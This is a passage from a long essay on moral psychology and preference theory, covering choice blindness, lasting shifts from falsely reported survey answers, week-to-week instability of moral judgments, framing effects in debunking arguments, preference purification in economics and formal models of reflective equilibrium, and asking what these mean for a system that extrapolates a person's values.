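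The result fits either explanation for participants' silence, since people who distrust the experimenter may check more carefully or may feel freer to complain. But the button let participants complain without interrupting or accusing anyone, and its label made it clear that this kind of answer was acceptable. Only about one in eight clicked it at the first swap, so reluctance to complain probably doesn't explain most of the missed face swaps in this experiment.

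A stronger test is to tell people in advance that there will be swaps. Johansson and colleagues had predicted that most people would then spot them immediately. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, reports that participants still miss swaps when told to look for them. Politeness can't explain these failures, because the experimenter has asked participants to report swaps. Some failures to notice are therefore real, at least for choices of this kind, but this test doesn't show what share are real when people have no warning.

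How people recall their choice also seems to affect whether they notice a swap. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Petitmengin and others in which participants detected 33 percent of swaps normally, but 80 percent after an interview designed to draw out how they had made the choice. Grassi and colleagues mention a study in which people caught almost every change made to their answers about their own rule-breaking, such as cheating in an exam. People can check such answers against their memory of what they did, but they may have no similar way to check a general principle about harming the innocent.

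### Shouldn't the wrong answer feel wrong?

Someone who forgets her rating of a moral statement can reread it and ask herself what she thinks, whereas someone who forgets which face she picked may have no way to find out. Participants in the moral survey did read the reversed statements aloud, and many still accepted the altered answers.

Choice blindness is a puzzle for the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, which holds that moral verdicts usually come from quick intuitions and that people find reasons for them afterwards. The model easily explains why people can produce reasons on demand. But as Hall and colleagues point out, if people had strong gut feelings about these issues, the reversed answers should have felt wrong.

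Vranka and Bahník (2016) tried to reconcile the two findings in *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* Participants judged whether various acts were wrong, then reread some of the descriptions and were shown the opposite of their original answer. Half saw the false answer while rereading the description, and the other half saw it only after they had finished. The researchers expected the second group to reject more false answers because they would already have had an intuition about the act before seeing the answer. They found no difference between the groups.

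Intuitions may still play a part despite a null result like this, since the change in timing may have been too subtle to matter. *A Cognitive Perspective on Moral Judgement*, a dissertation defended at Charles University in Prague in 2025, goes further and concludes from a choice-blindness study of moral scenarios that reasoning can influence moral intuitions with relative ease. That is possible, but many people may instead have had only weak intuitions about the cases to begin with.

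### Did the person make a mistake or change her mind?

Suppose the respondent who ticked "agree" beside a statement about euthanasia sincerely explains why she disagrees. Philosophers distinguish two interpretations. On the choice-error interpretation, she still agrees with the statement but wrongly believes that she disagrees. On the choice-change interpretation, she now disagrees and is mistaken only in thinking she always did.

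The choice-error interpretation is natural for the face experiments. A participant who cites the dark hair of the woman in the photo she is holding is trying to explain her earlier choice, but is wrong about which face she chose. The choice-change interpretation is more plausible for moral issues. Most people can see some merit on both sides of a question such as government surveillance, and having to defend one side may bring the reasons for it to mind. If someone argues sincerely and coherently for a position, as many participants did, we have some reason to believe she now holds it.

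The two interpretations may also describe successive stages. *Depolarizing American voters*, a study that gave false feedback to Democrats and Republicans, suggests that participants treat their survey answers as behaviour and infer the reasons behind it. On this account, a respondent first mistakes the altered tick for evidence of what she thinks, then argues for that view and may persuade herself. Vogel's brain scans are consistent with this account, since people explaining choices they never made used much the same brain network that people use to understand others.

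If a participant has changed her mind, it is less clear that she is confabulating. Her explanation of her original answer is confabulated, but the reasons she gives may be real reasons for the view she holds now. *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, a study by Olson, Artenie and colleagues of beliefs about avoiding unpleasant experiences, found that knowingly explaining a hypothetical answer also shifted beliefs, so deception may not be necessary.

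An extrapolating system would have to decide which of her answers to start from. If she made an error, it should use the first. If she changed her mind, the second answer is hers too, but she reached it only because someone misled her about the first. She is unlikely to accept a glued slip of paper as a reason to change her view of euthanasia, though she might well accept some of the arguments she thought of while defending the altered answer. The system could also cause such a change without lying, if it misunderstood her and read the wrong position back to her.

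One way to distinguish the two interpretations is to take the form away and ask for her view again. If she had only misidentified her answer, she should go back to agreeing, but if she had changed her mind, she should continue to disagree, at least for a while.

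## Do the changes last?

When people accept an altered answer as their own, part of its influence remains a week later. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues altered people's answers to political questions, took the form away, and asked the same questions again after a few minutes and after about a week.

### Altered answers after a week

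The first experiment had 140 participants, recruited on the campus of Lund University in Sweden. They rated on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 policy statements, such as that the state should take over responsibility for schools from municipalities. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant. The software had moved two of these four across the midpoint of the 100-point scale, to between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85. Half of the participants read out and confirmed each answer, while the other half also explained it. A "change" button stayed on the screen, and the experimenter pointed it out to anyone who hesitated.

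The two follow-up questionnaires were on paper and mixed the old statements with new ones. The researchers did not reveal the manipulation until the end. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people. In both experiments, participants corrected about half of the altered answers.

| | Exp. 1, minutes later | Exp. 1, a week later | Exp. 2, minutes later | Exp. 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
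| Accepted reversals: now on the other side | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Corrected reversals: now on the other side | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Untouched answers: now on the other side | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |
| All altered answers: now on the other side | 43% | 26% | 36% | 27% |
| Average shift caused by altering an answer | 12.8 points | 4.6 points | 12.1 points | 7.3 points |

The gap between accepted reversals and the rest is large, but participants themselves determined which reversals to accept. In the first experiment, they had rated their confidence at 56 out of 100 for answers whose reversals they accepted and 70 for those they corrected. Weakly held views might have moved more anyway. People who corrected an answer also marked it a second time, which may have helped them remember it.

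The software chose at random which statements to alter, so the fair comparison is between all altered answers, whether or not participants accepted them, and all untouched ones. In the first experiment, participants accepted 51.6 percent of the reversals. That puts about 26 percent of all altered answers on the other side after a week (0.516 × 41 + 0.484 × 10, using the published percentages), compared with 12 percent of untouched answers. Altering 100 answers therefore put about 14 more of them on the other side a week later in the first experiment, and about 10 more in the second.

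The average shifts come from the same randomised comparison. In the first experiment, altered answers initially moved 12.8 points further towards the false side than untouched ones did. A week later, the difference was 4.6 points. In the second experiment, it fell from 12.1 points to 7.3. About a third of the initial shift therefore remained after a week in the first experiment, and about three fifths in the second.

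These averages include the answers that people corrected. If correcting an answer completely undid the manipulation, the whole shift came from the accepted reversals, and dividing each average by the share accepted gives about 9 points after a week in the first experiment and 15 in the second. Strandberg and colleagues compare their own similar estimates for accepted reversals with the shift of about 10 points that Broockman and Kalla achieved in 2016 through ten-minute doorstep conversations about transgender people. The overall averages of 5 to 7 points are a fairer comparison, because Broockman and Kalla's average also includes people whom the conversation failed to move. That is still a large shift for such a brief manipulation that nobody reinforced during the week.

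The participants were mostly young, the topics were political and only partly moral, and nobody has followed the shifts beyond a week. Such shifts may not last in every domain. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Taya and others in which swapping faces changed people's preferences at first but had no effect a week later.

### Does explaining a false answer make the change larger?

In his doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg (2020) describes the effect as "much more accentuated" when participants also give confabulated arguments for the false answer. In both experiments, when participants accepted a reversal, those who explained their answer did initially move about 10 points further than those who only confirmed it.

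However, people who had to explain their answers also corrected more reversals (53 versus 44 percent in the first experiment, and 56 versus 46 percent in the second). The reversals they still accepted may therefore have involved weaker opinions, which would be easier to change. Across all altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points in each experiment, which could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, the researchers also timed the explanations, which lasted 93 seconds on average. People who spoke for longer shifted more if they had corrected the reversal, but not detectably more if they had accepted it. The researchers had the informal impression that some participants who made corrections began arguing for the false answer before they backtracked. Alternatively, people who were already torn may have both talked for longer and moved further. Arguing for a position plausibly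 strengthens it, since role-playing studies going back to the 1950s found that people who argued for a claim moved towards it more than people who did not. But the evidence from altered answers is weaker than the 10-point difference suggests.

### Could people have noticed and played along?

Some participants may have noticed the reversals and said nothing, as many did with swapped photographs in the Tübingen experiments. This possibility casts doubt on Strandberg and colleagues' argument that their participants were not simply giving the answers they thought the experimenter wanted, because the argument assumes that participants believed the altered answers were their own.

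Someone who noticed a reversal but didn't mention it might repeat the false answer a few minutes later to seem consistent. To do so after a week, she would have to remember which answers were false and still care about seeming consistent. A few people may have done this, but it is unlikely to explain the whole shift. Some of the fading could come from people who stopped pretending.

Even participants who noticed the swap may have changed their minds, by inventing reasons for the reversed answer and persuading themselves. This seems to have happened in Olson and colleagues' study. The lasting shift is therefore better evidence that attitudes changed than that people failed to notice the swap.

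A more serious alternative is that participants remember the false answer as their own and repeat it without reconsidering the issue. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people combine their memories of the original and altered answers, and that weighting the two equally would move people half the distance between them. In the first experiment, the original answers were on average 23 points from the midpoint of the scale, and the software placed the altered ones about 25 points on the other side, so half the distance is 24 points. Accepted answers initially moved by about 24 points. The match is partly coincidence, because accepted answers probably started closer to the midpoint than average.

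If memory explains the lasting change, someone could still disagree with a statement a week later without having been persuaded of anything. Asking her about a related policy she had never rated would help settle whether her opinion had changed. A new opinion should affect that answer more than a memory of having ticked "disagree" would.

### One counterexample, six hours later

People's support for a moral principle can also change for hours without deception. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) asked 195 people online to judge six short stories. For one group, the last story was Transplant, in which a surgeon can save five patients by killing a sixth for his organs. The other group's last story raised no moral question. Everyone then rated their support for the principle that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever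 means necessary to save the most lives". They used a slider without numbers or marks, which made it hard to remember and repeat their exact rating later.

Most people strongly endorse this principle, yet almost everyone thinks the surgeon in Transplant should not kill the patient. Sixty-seven participants returned about six hours later. Among them, those who had read Transplant had initially endorsed the principle less than the others (d = 0.79), and most of that difference remained at the follow-up (d = 0.59). With so few people, the later effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1. Horne and colleagues found no significant fading, but they could easily have missed some. Dropouts had given similar initial ratings to those who returned, so dropout probably doesn't explain the result.

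This change is easier to defend than one caused by an altered form, because Transplant gives a person a reason to revise the principle, and she might well be glad someone showed her the case. But how firmly she held the principle that evening still depended partly on whether she happened to have read Transplant that morning.

### How much moral judgments change on their own

Moral judgments also change when nobody tries to change them. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, an agent could sacrifice one person to save several. Each participant saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, with only the characters' names changed, so neither order effects nor ordinary framing effects can explain the changes in judgment.

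Participants changed 49 percent of their ratings on a seven-point scale, and 14 percent of the ratings crossed the midpoint, reversing the verdict. The reversal rate was 8 percent in Transplant, 10 percent in Push and 20 percent in a case about diverting poisonous gas, the highest of the six cases. More than half of the participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66, similar to the figures for other moral questionnaires, so dilemmas do not seem unusually unstable. Within-subjects studies of framing need baseline figures like these.

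Few of these changes seem to result from further thought. After a third session, 16 percent of participants said they had changed their minds about at least one case after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people accounted for only about 19 percent of the reversals between the first two sessions. People don't always know why their answers changed, but the pattern of changes also suggests that further thought played little part. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a master's thesis based on the same experiment, Rehren (2020) found that people who moved in one direction between two sessions tended to move back in the next (the slope relating the two changes was −0.39).

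If every change were lasting and independent of the one before, this slope would be about 0. If people had fixed opinions and their answers fluctuated around them, it would be about −0.5, because each change would combine the fluctuations of two sessions, and successive changes would share only the middle session. The observed slope is much closer to −0.5, so most of the movement looks like fluctuation.

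Rehren also analysed data from 127 people who had rated general moral statements about topics such as harm and fairness. Depending on the topic, 13 to 20 percent of answers reversed over two and a half years, and 10 to 15 percent over the following year. These rates are close to the one-week rate for dilemmas. The questions and scales differ, but if moral opinions drifted steadily, we would expect far more reversals after years than after days.

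In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied people's choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

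This instability limits how well a system can predict a person's judgments. Keswani and colleagues trained simple AI models on some of each participant's choices and tested them on others. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable group, errors also generally increased with the number of questions since training. The models can't distinguish a person in this group who is becoming clearer about her values from one who is just getting tired, because both can make the same choices.

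Asking for reasons can help to tell these apart, but it can also change the answer. In an interview study on the same topic, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their view of whether a feature mattered while reasoning about it, although nobody had altered their answers. Two of them changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count.

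### Induced shifts compared with ordinary change

The untouched answers in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments are the best baseline for the altered ones, because they come from the same people over the same week. About 12 percent of the untouched answers changed sides in the first experiment and 17 percent in the second, similar to the 14 percent for dilemmas. Altering an answer raised these rates to 26 and 27 percent. After a week, the manipulation had therefore added about as many changes as ordinary fluctuation in the first experiment and rather fewer in the second.

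The induced shift is also smaller than a single answer typically changes on its own. In the dilemma study, 49 percent of ratings changed, by an average of 1.93 points, so the average change across all ratings was about 0.95 points, or 16 percent of the scale's range. Altering a political answer shifted responses by an average of 5 to 7 percent of the range after a week. The counterexample's effect after six hours (d = 0.59) is also smaller than ordinary changes in dilemma ratings, which have a standard deviation of about 0.8 in the same units, given a correlation of 0.66. These comparisons are only rough because they cross different topics and scales.

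But ordinary fluctuations go in both directions and mostly cancel out, while the manipulation pushes answers in the direction the experimenter chose. In Strandberg and colleagues' first experiment, the untouched answers moved by an average of only about 2 points over the week. An extrapolating system could therefore remove much of the fluctuation by asking someone the same question several times and averaging her answers, but this would not remove a shift that was present every time, such as one caused by a false belief about what she had said before.

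## Do these effects show error, or that there was no settled judgment to find?

Correcting someone's answers for a shift makes sense only if the shift hides a settled judgment. Philosophers writing about framing and order effects have mostly assumed that there is a right answer, and have asked whether the effects show that people often miss it. Economists find similar effects in everyday choices, and some doubt that there is always a true preference to recover.

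### The argument from unreliability

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author of the meta-analysis of valence framing, argues against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without being able to infer them from anything else. He treats order as part of a case's frame, along with wording. In Demaree-Cotton's presentation, his argument has five steps:

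1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, they need support from other beliefs to be justified in holding those intuitions.
2. Where moral intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions need support from other beliefs.

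Framing effects suggest that moral judgment is unreliable because they produce inconsistent verdicts. Suppose someone would call diverting the trolley wrong after reading the "kill" wording and permissible after reading the "save" wording. Both wordings describe the same facts, so one of her verdicts must be mistaken, even if nobody knows which. If her way of forming moral beliefs often produces such pairs, it often produces mistakes.

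Critics who deny that the two wordings are equivalent reject this step, and *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons* (Żuradzki, 2022) suggests that some shifts may rest on good moral reasons. Even critics who accept the equivalence can ask where the extra support would come from. *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* (Kumar and May, 2019) points out that Sinnott-Armstrong himself says everyday moral reasoning can't start without intuitions. Support for one intuition must therefore come partly from others, as it does in reflective equilibrium. Relying on other intuitions is a more serious problem if frames affect most of them rather than a few.

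### How many people does a frame move?

Demaree-Cotton accepts that unreliable intuitions need support, but denies that every framing effect, however small, makes an intuition unreliable. She thinks reliability depends on how likely it is that the person would have given a contradictory verdict if the frame alone had been different. She objects that Sinnott-Armstrong calls this probability large without estimating it.

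Demaree-Cotton estimates the share of people whose answer depends on order by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron (1996), participants read about a man who sells a car and lies about a defect. Among those who first read a version in which the buyer was a stranger, 88 percent rated the lie as worse if told to a friend. Among those who read the friend version first, 66 percent did. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton concludes that 78 percent of people would have given the same answer in either order.

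Across 30 statistically significant effects, Demaree-Cotton's estimates of this unaffected share range from 60 to 96 percent and average 80. Sinnott-Armstrong gives no exact cutoff for reliability, but he says that a 45 percent chance of error is too high. Demaree-Cotton thinks that 80 percent is probably good enough for a belief to be justified until someone finds a reason to doubt it. She also suspects that the studies exaggerate the problem, because they use strange dilemmas that few people have strong opinions about. But 26 of the 30 effects are order effects, and none comes from comparing "saved" with "die", so her average is weak evidence about valence framing.

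The original disease problem shows why McDonald and colleagues object to this use of group differences. The certain option attracted 72 percent of people with the "saved" wording and 22 percent with the "die" wording. If each person has a definite answer to each wording, there are four kinds of people:

- a percent choose the certain option under both wordings.
- b percent choose the gamble under both.
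- f percent follow the usual pattern, choosing the certain option under "saved" and the gamble under "die".
- g percent do the reverse.

If the two groups were comparable, a + f = 72 and a + g = 22, so f − g = 50. The wording moves f + g percent of people, which equals 50 + 2g. If nobody goes against the usual pattern, g is zero and the wording moves 50 percent. But g could be as high as 22, in which case f is 72, a is zero, b is 6, and the wording moves 94 percent.

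If a fraction p of one group and a fraction q of the other give a certain answer, the fraction of people whose answer depends on the frame is at least the difference between p and q. It is at most p + q or 2 − p − q, whichever is smaller. Demaree-Cotton assumes in an aside that the frame shifts nobody's answer in the opposite direction to its overall effect, so her estimates are minimums.

| Judgment | Share agreeing under each frame | Fewest people moved | Most people moved |
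|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem: choose the certain option | 72% / 22% | 50% | 94% |
| Lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger | 88% / 66% | 22% | 46% |
| Switch is acceptable (Italian law students) | 94% / 78% | 16% | 28% |
| Push is acceptable (the same students) | 48% / 46% | 2% | 94% |

The range is narrow where most people agree under both frames, as the Italian students did about Switch. When opinion is evenly divided, we can learn very little from group averages. Order barely changed the students' average verdict on Push, but these figures are consistent with it having changed nearly everyone's. The upper limits are probably far above the true values, because the usual explanations of these effects give no reason to expect large numbers of people to move against the pattern. Still, g is unlikely to be zero, because some people's answers change even when the frame stays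 the same. Some studies also had small groups, which makes their limits uncertain.

The error rate due to framing is also lower than the share of people moved. If one of the two answers is correct, someone whose verdict depends on the frame is right under one frame and wrong under the other. If the two frames are equally common, framing therefore makes half of these people wrong at any given time. For the disease problem, that is between 25 and 47 percent of all answers, a range that includes Sinnott-Armstrong's 45 percent. For Demaree-Cotton's average of 20 percent moved, it is 10 percent. The other 80 percent could still be wrong for other reasons.

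Real situations may also contain several frames at once. If three frames each independently swayed 20 percent of people, only about 51 percent would be unaffected by all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Demaree-Cotton raises this possibility and notes that nobody has tested how multiple frames interact. If every frame swayed the same people, the unaffected share would stay much closer to 80 percent.

Even an exact error rate wouldn't settle whether intuitions need support. McDonald and colleagues point out that how much unreliability is too much is a normative question, and that the answer can depend on the stakes. An error rate that hardly matters when people judge a hypothetical trolley case may be unacceptable when a judgment could break up a family.

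### Doubting all moral beliefs or only some

Joshua May relies on Demaree-Cotton's findings in a broader defence of moral reasoning. *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (May, 2019) argues that reasoning, much of it unconscious, shapes ordinary moral judgments. For example, people infer how much harm an act caused and whether the agent intended it. To discredit a large class of such judgments, a critic has to show both that they are based mainly on some factor and that the factor is morally irrelevant. May thinks critics rarely manage both. Disgust at a corrupt politician can influence a moral judgment, but it usually responds to something relevant. The order in which cases are presented is plainly irrelevant, but May thinks it leaves the vast majority of moral beliefs unchanged.

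Kumar and May add that in most of the studies Sinnott-Armstrong cites, the average answer stays on the same side of the scale when the frame changes. This is weak evidence that individuals keep their verdicts, because an average can stay on one side while many people move to the other. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, even the average for Switch crossed the midpoint. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, criticise May's estimates and argue that framing effects would still be a problem even if he were right about their size.

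A frame can also decide a verdict without being its main basis. If someone finds the reasons for and against diverting the trolley almost evenly balanced, either verdict would rest mainly on those reasons, but the order of the cases may determine which one she gives. May could then be right that her belief is reasonably well grounded, even though no one could predict it without knowing the order. His defence therefore supports the justification of moral beliefs better than their predictability.

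May and Kumar do accept narrower attempts to discredit moral beliefs. If someone learned that she denied any duty to help refugees mainly because they were far away, she would have a reason to reconsider that belief without doubting all her others. Hermann (2017) also disputes Sinnott-Armstrong's inference that a high overall error rate means every moral belief needs confirmation. The experiments support this selective approach better than a blanket conclusion about moral intuitions. They give people reason to distrust a verdict on Switch that they reached just after judging Push, but much less reason to distrust their condemnation of Push.

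Even when an irrelevant factor changes a belief, the change may not discredit the belief. Demaree-Cotton argues in *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology* that this depends on how the factor influences the belief. If judging Push first makes someone notice a relevant feature of Switch, their new verdict can rest on that feature even though the order is irrelevant. The evidence that people learn from Push in this way is limited, so her point probably applies to only some of the changed verdicts.

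### A hidden judgment or a constructed one

These philosophers mainly ask whether moral judgments influenced by framing are justified. If we want to predict what a person would conclude, it also matters whether she has a judgment of her own that the frame could distort.

One possibility is that the respondent has a settled judgment, and her answer is that judgment plus a shift caused by framing or order and some random variation. If her settled rating of Switch is 3 and judging Push first adds 1, she will answer about 4, and someone who knows the size of the shift can subtract it.

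The other possibility is that she has no rating of Switch until someone asks for one. She then constructs an answer from whatever considerations come to mind, and the frame affects which ones do. Without any frame she would give no answer, so there is no undistorted rating to recover. Thoma (2026) notes in *The precision fallacy* that decision scientists often think of preferences this way, citing Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's overview, *The Construction of Preference*.

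It is hard to tell which account is true of a given person. People's ratings of dilemmas seem to fluctuate around a fairly fixed level from week to week, which suggests settled judgments. But someone who constructs her answer each time would also give similar answers if the question and her values stayed the same. Averaging across frames doesn't help either, because any set of ratings has an average. The midpoint between Schwitzgebel and Cushman's two averages for Switch is 3.7, but that doesn't mean anyone holds that view.

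A better sign of a settled judgment is giving much the same answer however the case is presented. By this test, more people probably have a settled judgment about Push than about Switch, although the group averages leave some doubt even about Push.

A person can be mistaken even if she has no settled judgment. If diverting the trolley is wrong whatever anyone thinks, someone who comes up with the answer "permissible" on the spot is mistaken. But we could know that diverting it is wrong and still not know what she would conclude, which is what an extrapolating system is meant to work out.

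### Removing bias from preferences

Economists traditionally measure how well off people are by how far they get what they choose. This is difficult when choices depend on irrelevant features of the situation. A common remedy is to work out what the person would have chosen without mistakes and treat that as her true preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this "preference purification" in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

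Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a method for cases such as a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but the answers conflict. The doctor fits a model to the answers, with a term for how much more the patient weighs losses than gains. The doctor then sets this term to neutral and calculates what the patient would prefer. One could try the same with the disease problem, by estimating how much worse deaths seem when the wording presents them as losses and removing the difference.

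Infante and colleagues doubt that removing a supposed bias from someone's choices reveals what the person truly prefers. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who chose between receiving a mug and receiving money valued the mug at $3.12. Already having a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. An economist who treats the reluctance to lose the mug as a bias will favour the lower figure, but the students' choices don't show that the reluctance is a mistake.

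Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, people sometimes pay more than they need to for the same energy because the tariffs are confusing, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less. Fred's choice between the boxes is similar, but in the mug case there is no comparable standard for calling a choice a mistake.

They think the root problem is that economists imagine an inner rational agent trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology. In this picture, removing the shell would reveal the agent's consistent preferences. But rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones, and nobody has explained how the inner agent would arrive at a complete set of preferences.

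They illustrate this with a man called Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all available information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much healthier the fruit would be. But if Joe's values don't determine how to weigh pleasure against health, SuperReasoner cannot calculate which to choose. He may still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and he makes no error of reasoning if he takes it.

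SuperReasoner closely resembles the person in Yudkowsky's proposal who knows more and thinks faster. If Infante and colleagues are right, knowledge and speed alone don't guarantee an answer that is independent of how the question is framed.

The comparison with moral judgment is imperfect, because people don't much mind if the position of a cake decides what they eat, but they would presumably object if the order of two stories decided whether they thought it permissible to kill someone. A moral SuperReasoner might therefore insist on giving the same verdict in both orders, but he would still need a reason to pick one verdict over the other. Without one, he would have to pick arbitrarily, and Infante and colleagues argue that a preference created this way was hardly present in Joe all along.

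Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by appealing not to an inner agent but to structural rationality, roughly the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together. Thoma grants that people ought to have consistent and precise preferences, but argues that this doesn't determine which ones. Her example is a renter choosing between two equally priced flats, one small with a short commute and the other large, close to nature and far from work. The renter keeps changing her mind depending on whether she has just had an annoying commute. Perhaps rationality requires her to settle on one flat and stick with it, but what she wants may not determine which. Thoma calls it a fallacy to infer from the demand for precise preferences that economists can measure the person's welfare precisely.

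Thoma also warns that when people's desires don't settle a choice, analysts are likely to settle it with their own values. Advocates of steering people's choices, for example, tend to assume that people really prefer healthy food, even when someone's own desires would fit either option. She doesn't claim that all inconsistency comes from vague or unsettled desires, and some of it surely comes from ordinary mistakes. Whether purification can work therefore depends on the source of the inconsistency, which can't be identified from people's inconsistent choices alone.

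### Rankings that hold in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without hidden preferences. They respect a person's choices where those choices agree across frames and accept that her preference is ambiguous where they don't. Their rule ranks option x above option y, written x P* y, if in every frame the analyst admits, the person never chooses y when x is also available. If her choices within each frame follow a consistent ranking, this means she must rank x above y in every admitted frame.

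The rule is about a person's own welfare, but it can apply to moral verdicts if "chooses" is replaced with "judges best". Suppose Fred is considering the disease problem with a third option, doing nothing, under which all 600 people die. With the "saved" wording, he ranks the certain option first, the gamble second and doing nothing last. With the "die" wording, he swaps the first two. Suppose also that a third wording, which describes the certain option as condemning 400 people to death, leads him to rank the gamble first, doing nothing second and the certain option last.

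| Frames admitted | What the rule concludes |
|---|---|
| "Saved" only | Certain option above gamble, gamble above doing nothing |
| "Die" only | Gamble above certain option, certain option above doing nothing |
| "Saved" and "die" | Both programs above doing nothing, but neither program above the other |
| "Saved", "die" and "condemning" | Gamble above doing nothing, and no other ranking |

Either of the first two frames alone gives a complete ranking, but the two rankings differ on which program is better. Admitting both frames removes the conflict by leaving the programs unranked. Each additional frame can remove rankings but never add one, so admitting every imaginable wording might leave almost nothing ranked. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge this danger and suggest leaving out situations that confuse or manipulate the person.

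Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule never ranks options in a circle if the analyst knows how the person would choose from every finite set of options. They also prove that it never overrules a choice made in an admitted frame, and that no other rule with this property ranks more pairs of options. So neither of Fred's choices between the two programs counts as an error unless the analyst excludes the frame in which he made it. Sinnott-Armstrong would say that if one program is morally better, Fred was wrong at least once, a claim that Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not address.

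Infante and colleagues call the basic rule "rather unhelpful" because it leaves so much ambiguous. Thoma sees that ambiguity as a reason to prefer the rule to purification, because people's preferences often are indeterminate. How much the rule leaves open depends on how much the frames change people's judgments. Suppose Fred accepts diverting the trolley to save at least three people if he judges Switch first, but only to save at least eight if he has just judged Push. Under the rule, diverting it would then be acceptable to save ten people and unacceptable to save two. The rule would leave open only the cases of three to seven people.

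Some moral questions may work like this. In Wiegmann and Waldmann's experiments, judging Push first brought the average rating of Switch close to the midpoint when three lives were at stake, but left it on the approving side when 1,000 were. These are group averages, so some individuals may still have changed sides.

The result also depends on what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the choice. A car's colour would, so it is part of the option. The order in which someone reads Switch and Push is part of the act of choosing, so it counts as a frame. Other features are harder to classify. Sinnott-Armstrong, unlike Demaree-Cotton, treats changing the agent from "John" to "you" as a mere difference in framing. Bernheim and Rangel say that analysts can draw the line in different places, and that their method at least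 shows the source of a disagreement.

Frames are easiest to exclude when they impair someone's thinking or leave out information. This would justify excluding DeKay's descriptions that state only half of each outcome, but complete "saved" and "die" descriptions would both remain. Asking Fred which of the two he trusts more would also require a frame because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, letting someone choose between choice situations only creates another choice situation.

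## Would longer reflection cancel the initial shift?

If careful reflection led a person to the same conclusions wherever she started, framing and order effects would do no lasting harm. Someone who condemned Switch because she had just judged Push would eventually reach the same view as if she had started with Switch, and an extrapolating system could present the cases in either order. But if her conclusions depend on where she starts, a small initial shift could determine which moral theory she ends up with. In the experiment on philosophers, making participants reflect for a minute or two did not shrink the effects, but that is weak evidence about what months of thought would do. Philosophers have long argued about where such reflection would lead, and some have begun to simulate it.

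### One end point or several?

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, recounts a 2010 argument by Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath. They asked whether a single person with a single starting point would reach a unique reflective equilibrium, and whether people with different starting points would all reach the same one. They granted the first for the sake of argument but denied the second, and concluded that the method is too weak to justify beliefs.

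Framing effects blur this distinction. A person who would form different initial judgments under two wordings has two possible starting points, just as two people would. She could then reach two different end points, even if each starting point leads to only one.

Daniel Bonevac argued in 2004 that even from a single starting point, a person may reach different results depending on the order in which she makes her adjustments. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she may revise either, and her choice affects which conflicts she meets next. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* adds that a person's conclusions might never settle and might keep changing as she reviews arguments she has already considered.

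Defenders of reflective equilibrium mostly accept that it may have several end points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon advises people who reach different equilibria to trace where they diverged, ask who made the better decision there, and revise their views if necessary. If both paths still seem sound, he concludes that both views may be equally justified. Michael DePaul, whom Freivogel quotes, expects people to converge on a small number of moral views "with significant differences".

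These replies may well be enough to defend the claim that reflection justifies beliefs. They are less useful for prediction, because two equally justified views can still conflict on whether to divert a trolley. A person could apply Scanlon's advice to the two views she might reach, but only if someone worked out both and showed them to her.

### A formal model

The dispute was hard to resolve while descriptions of reflective equilibrium were vague. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the method into a procedure that a computer can follow.

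The model contains a fixed list of N sentences about a topic. A person can accept each sentence, reject it or leave it open, and her answers are her commitments. Her theory is a consistent set of principles from the same list. A fixed set of valid arguments determines what the principles imply. Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, rate the combination of commitments and theory:

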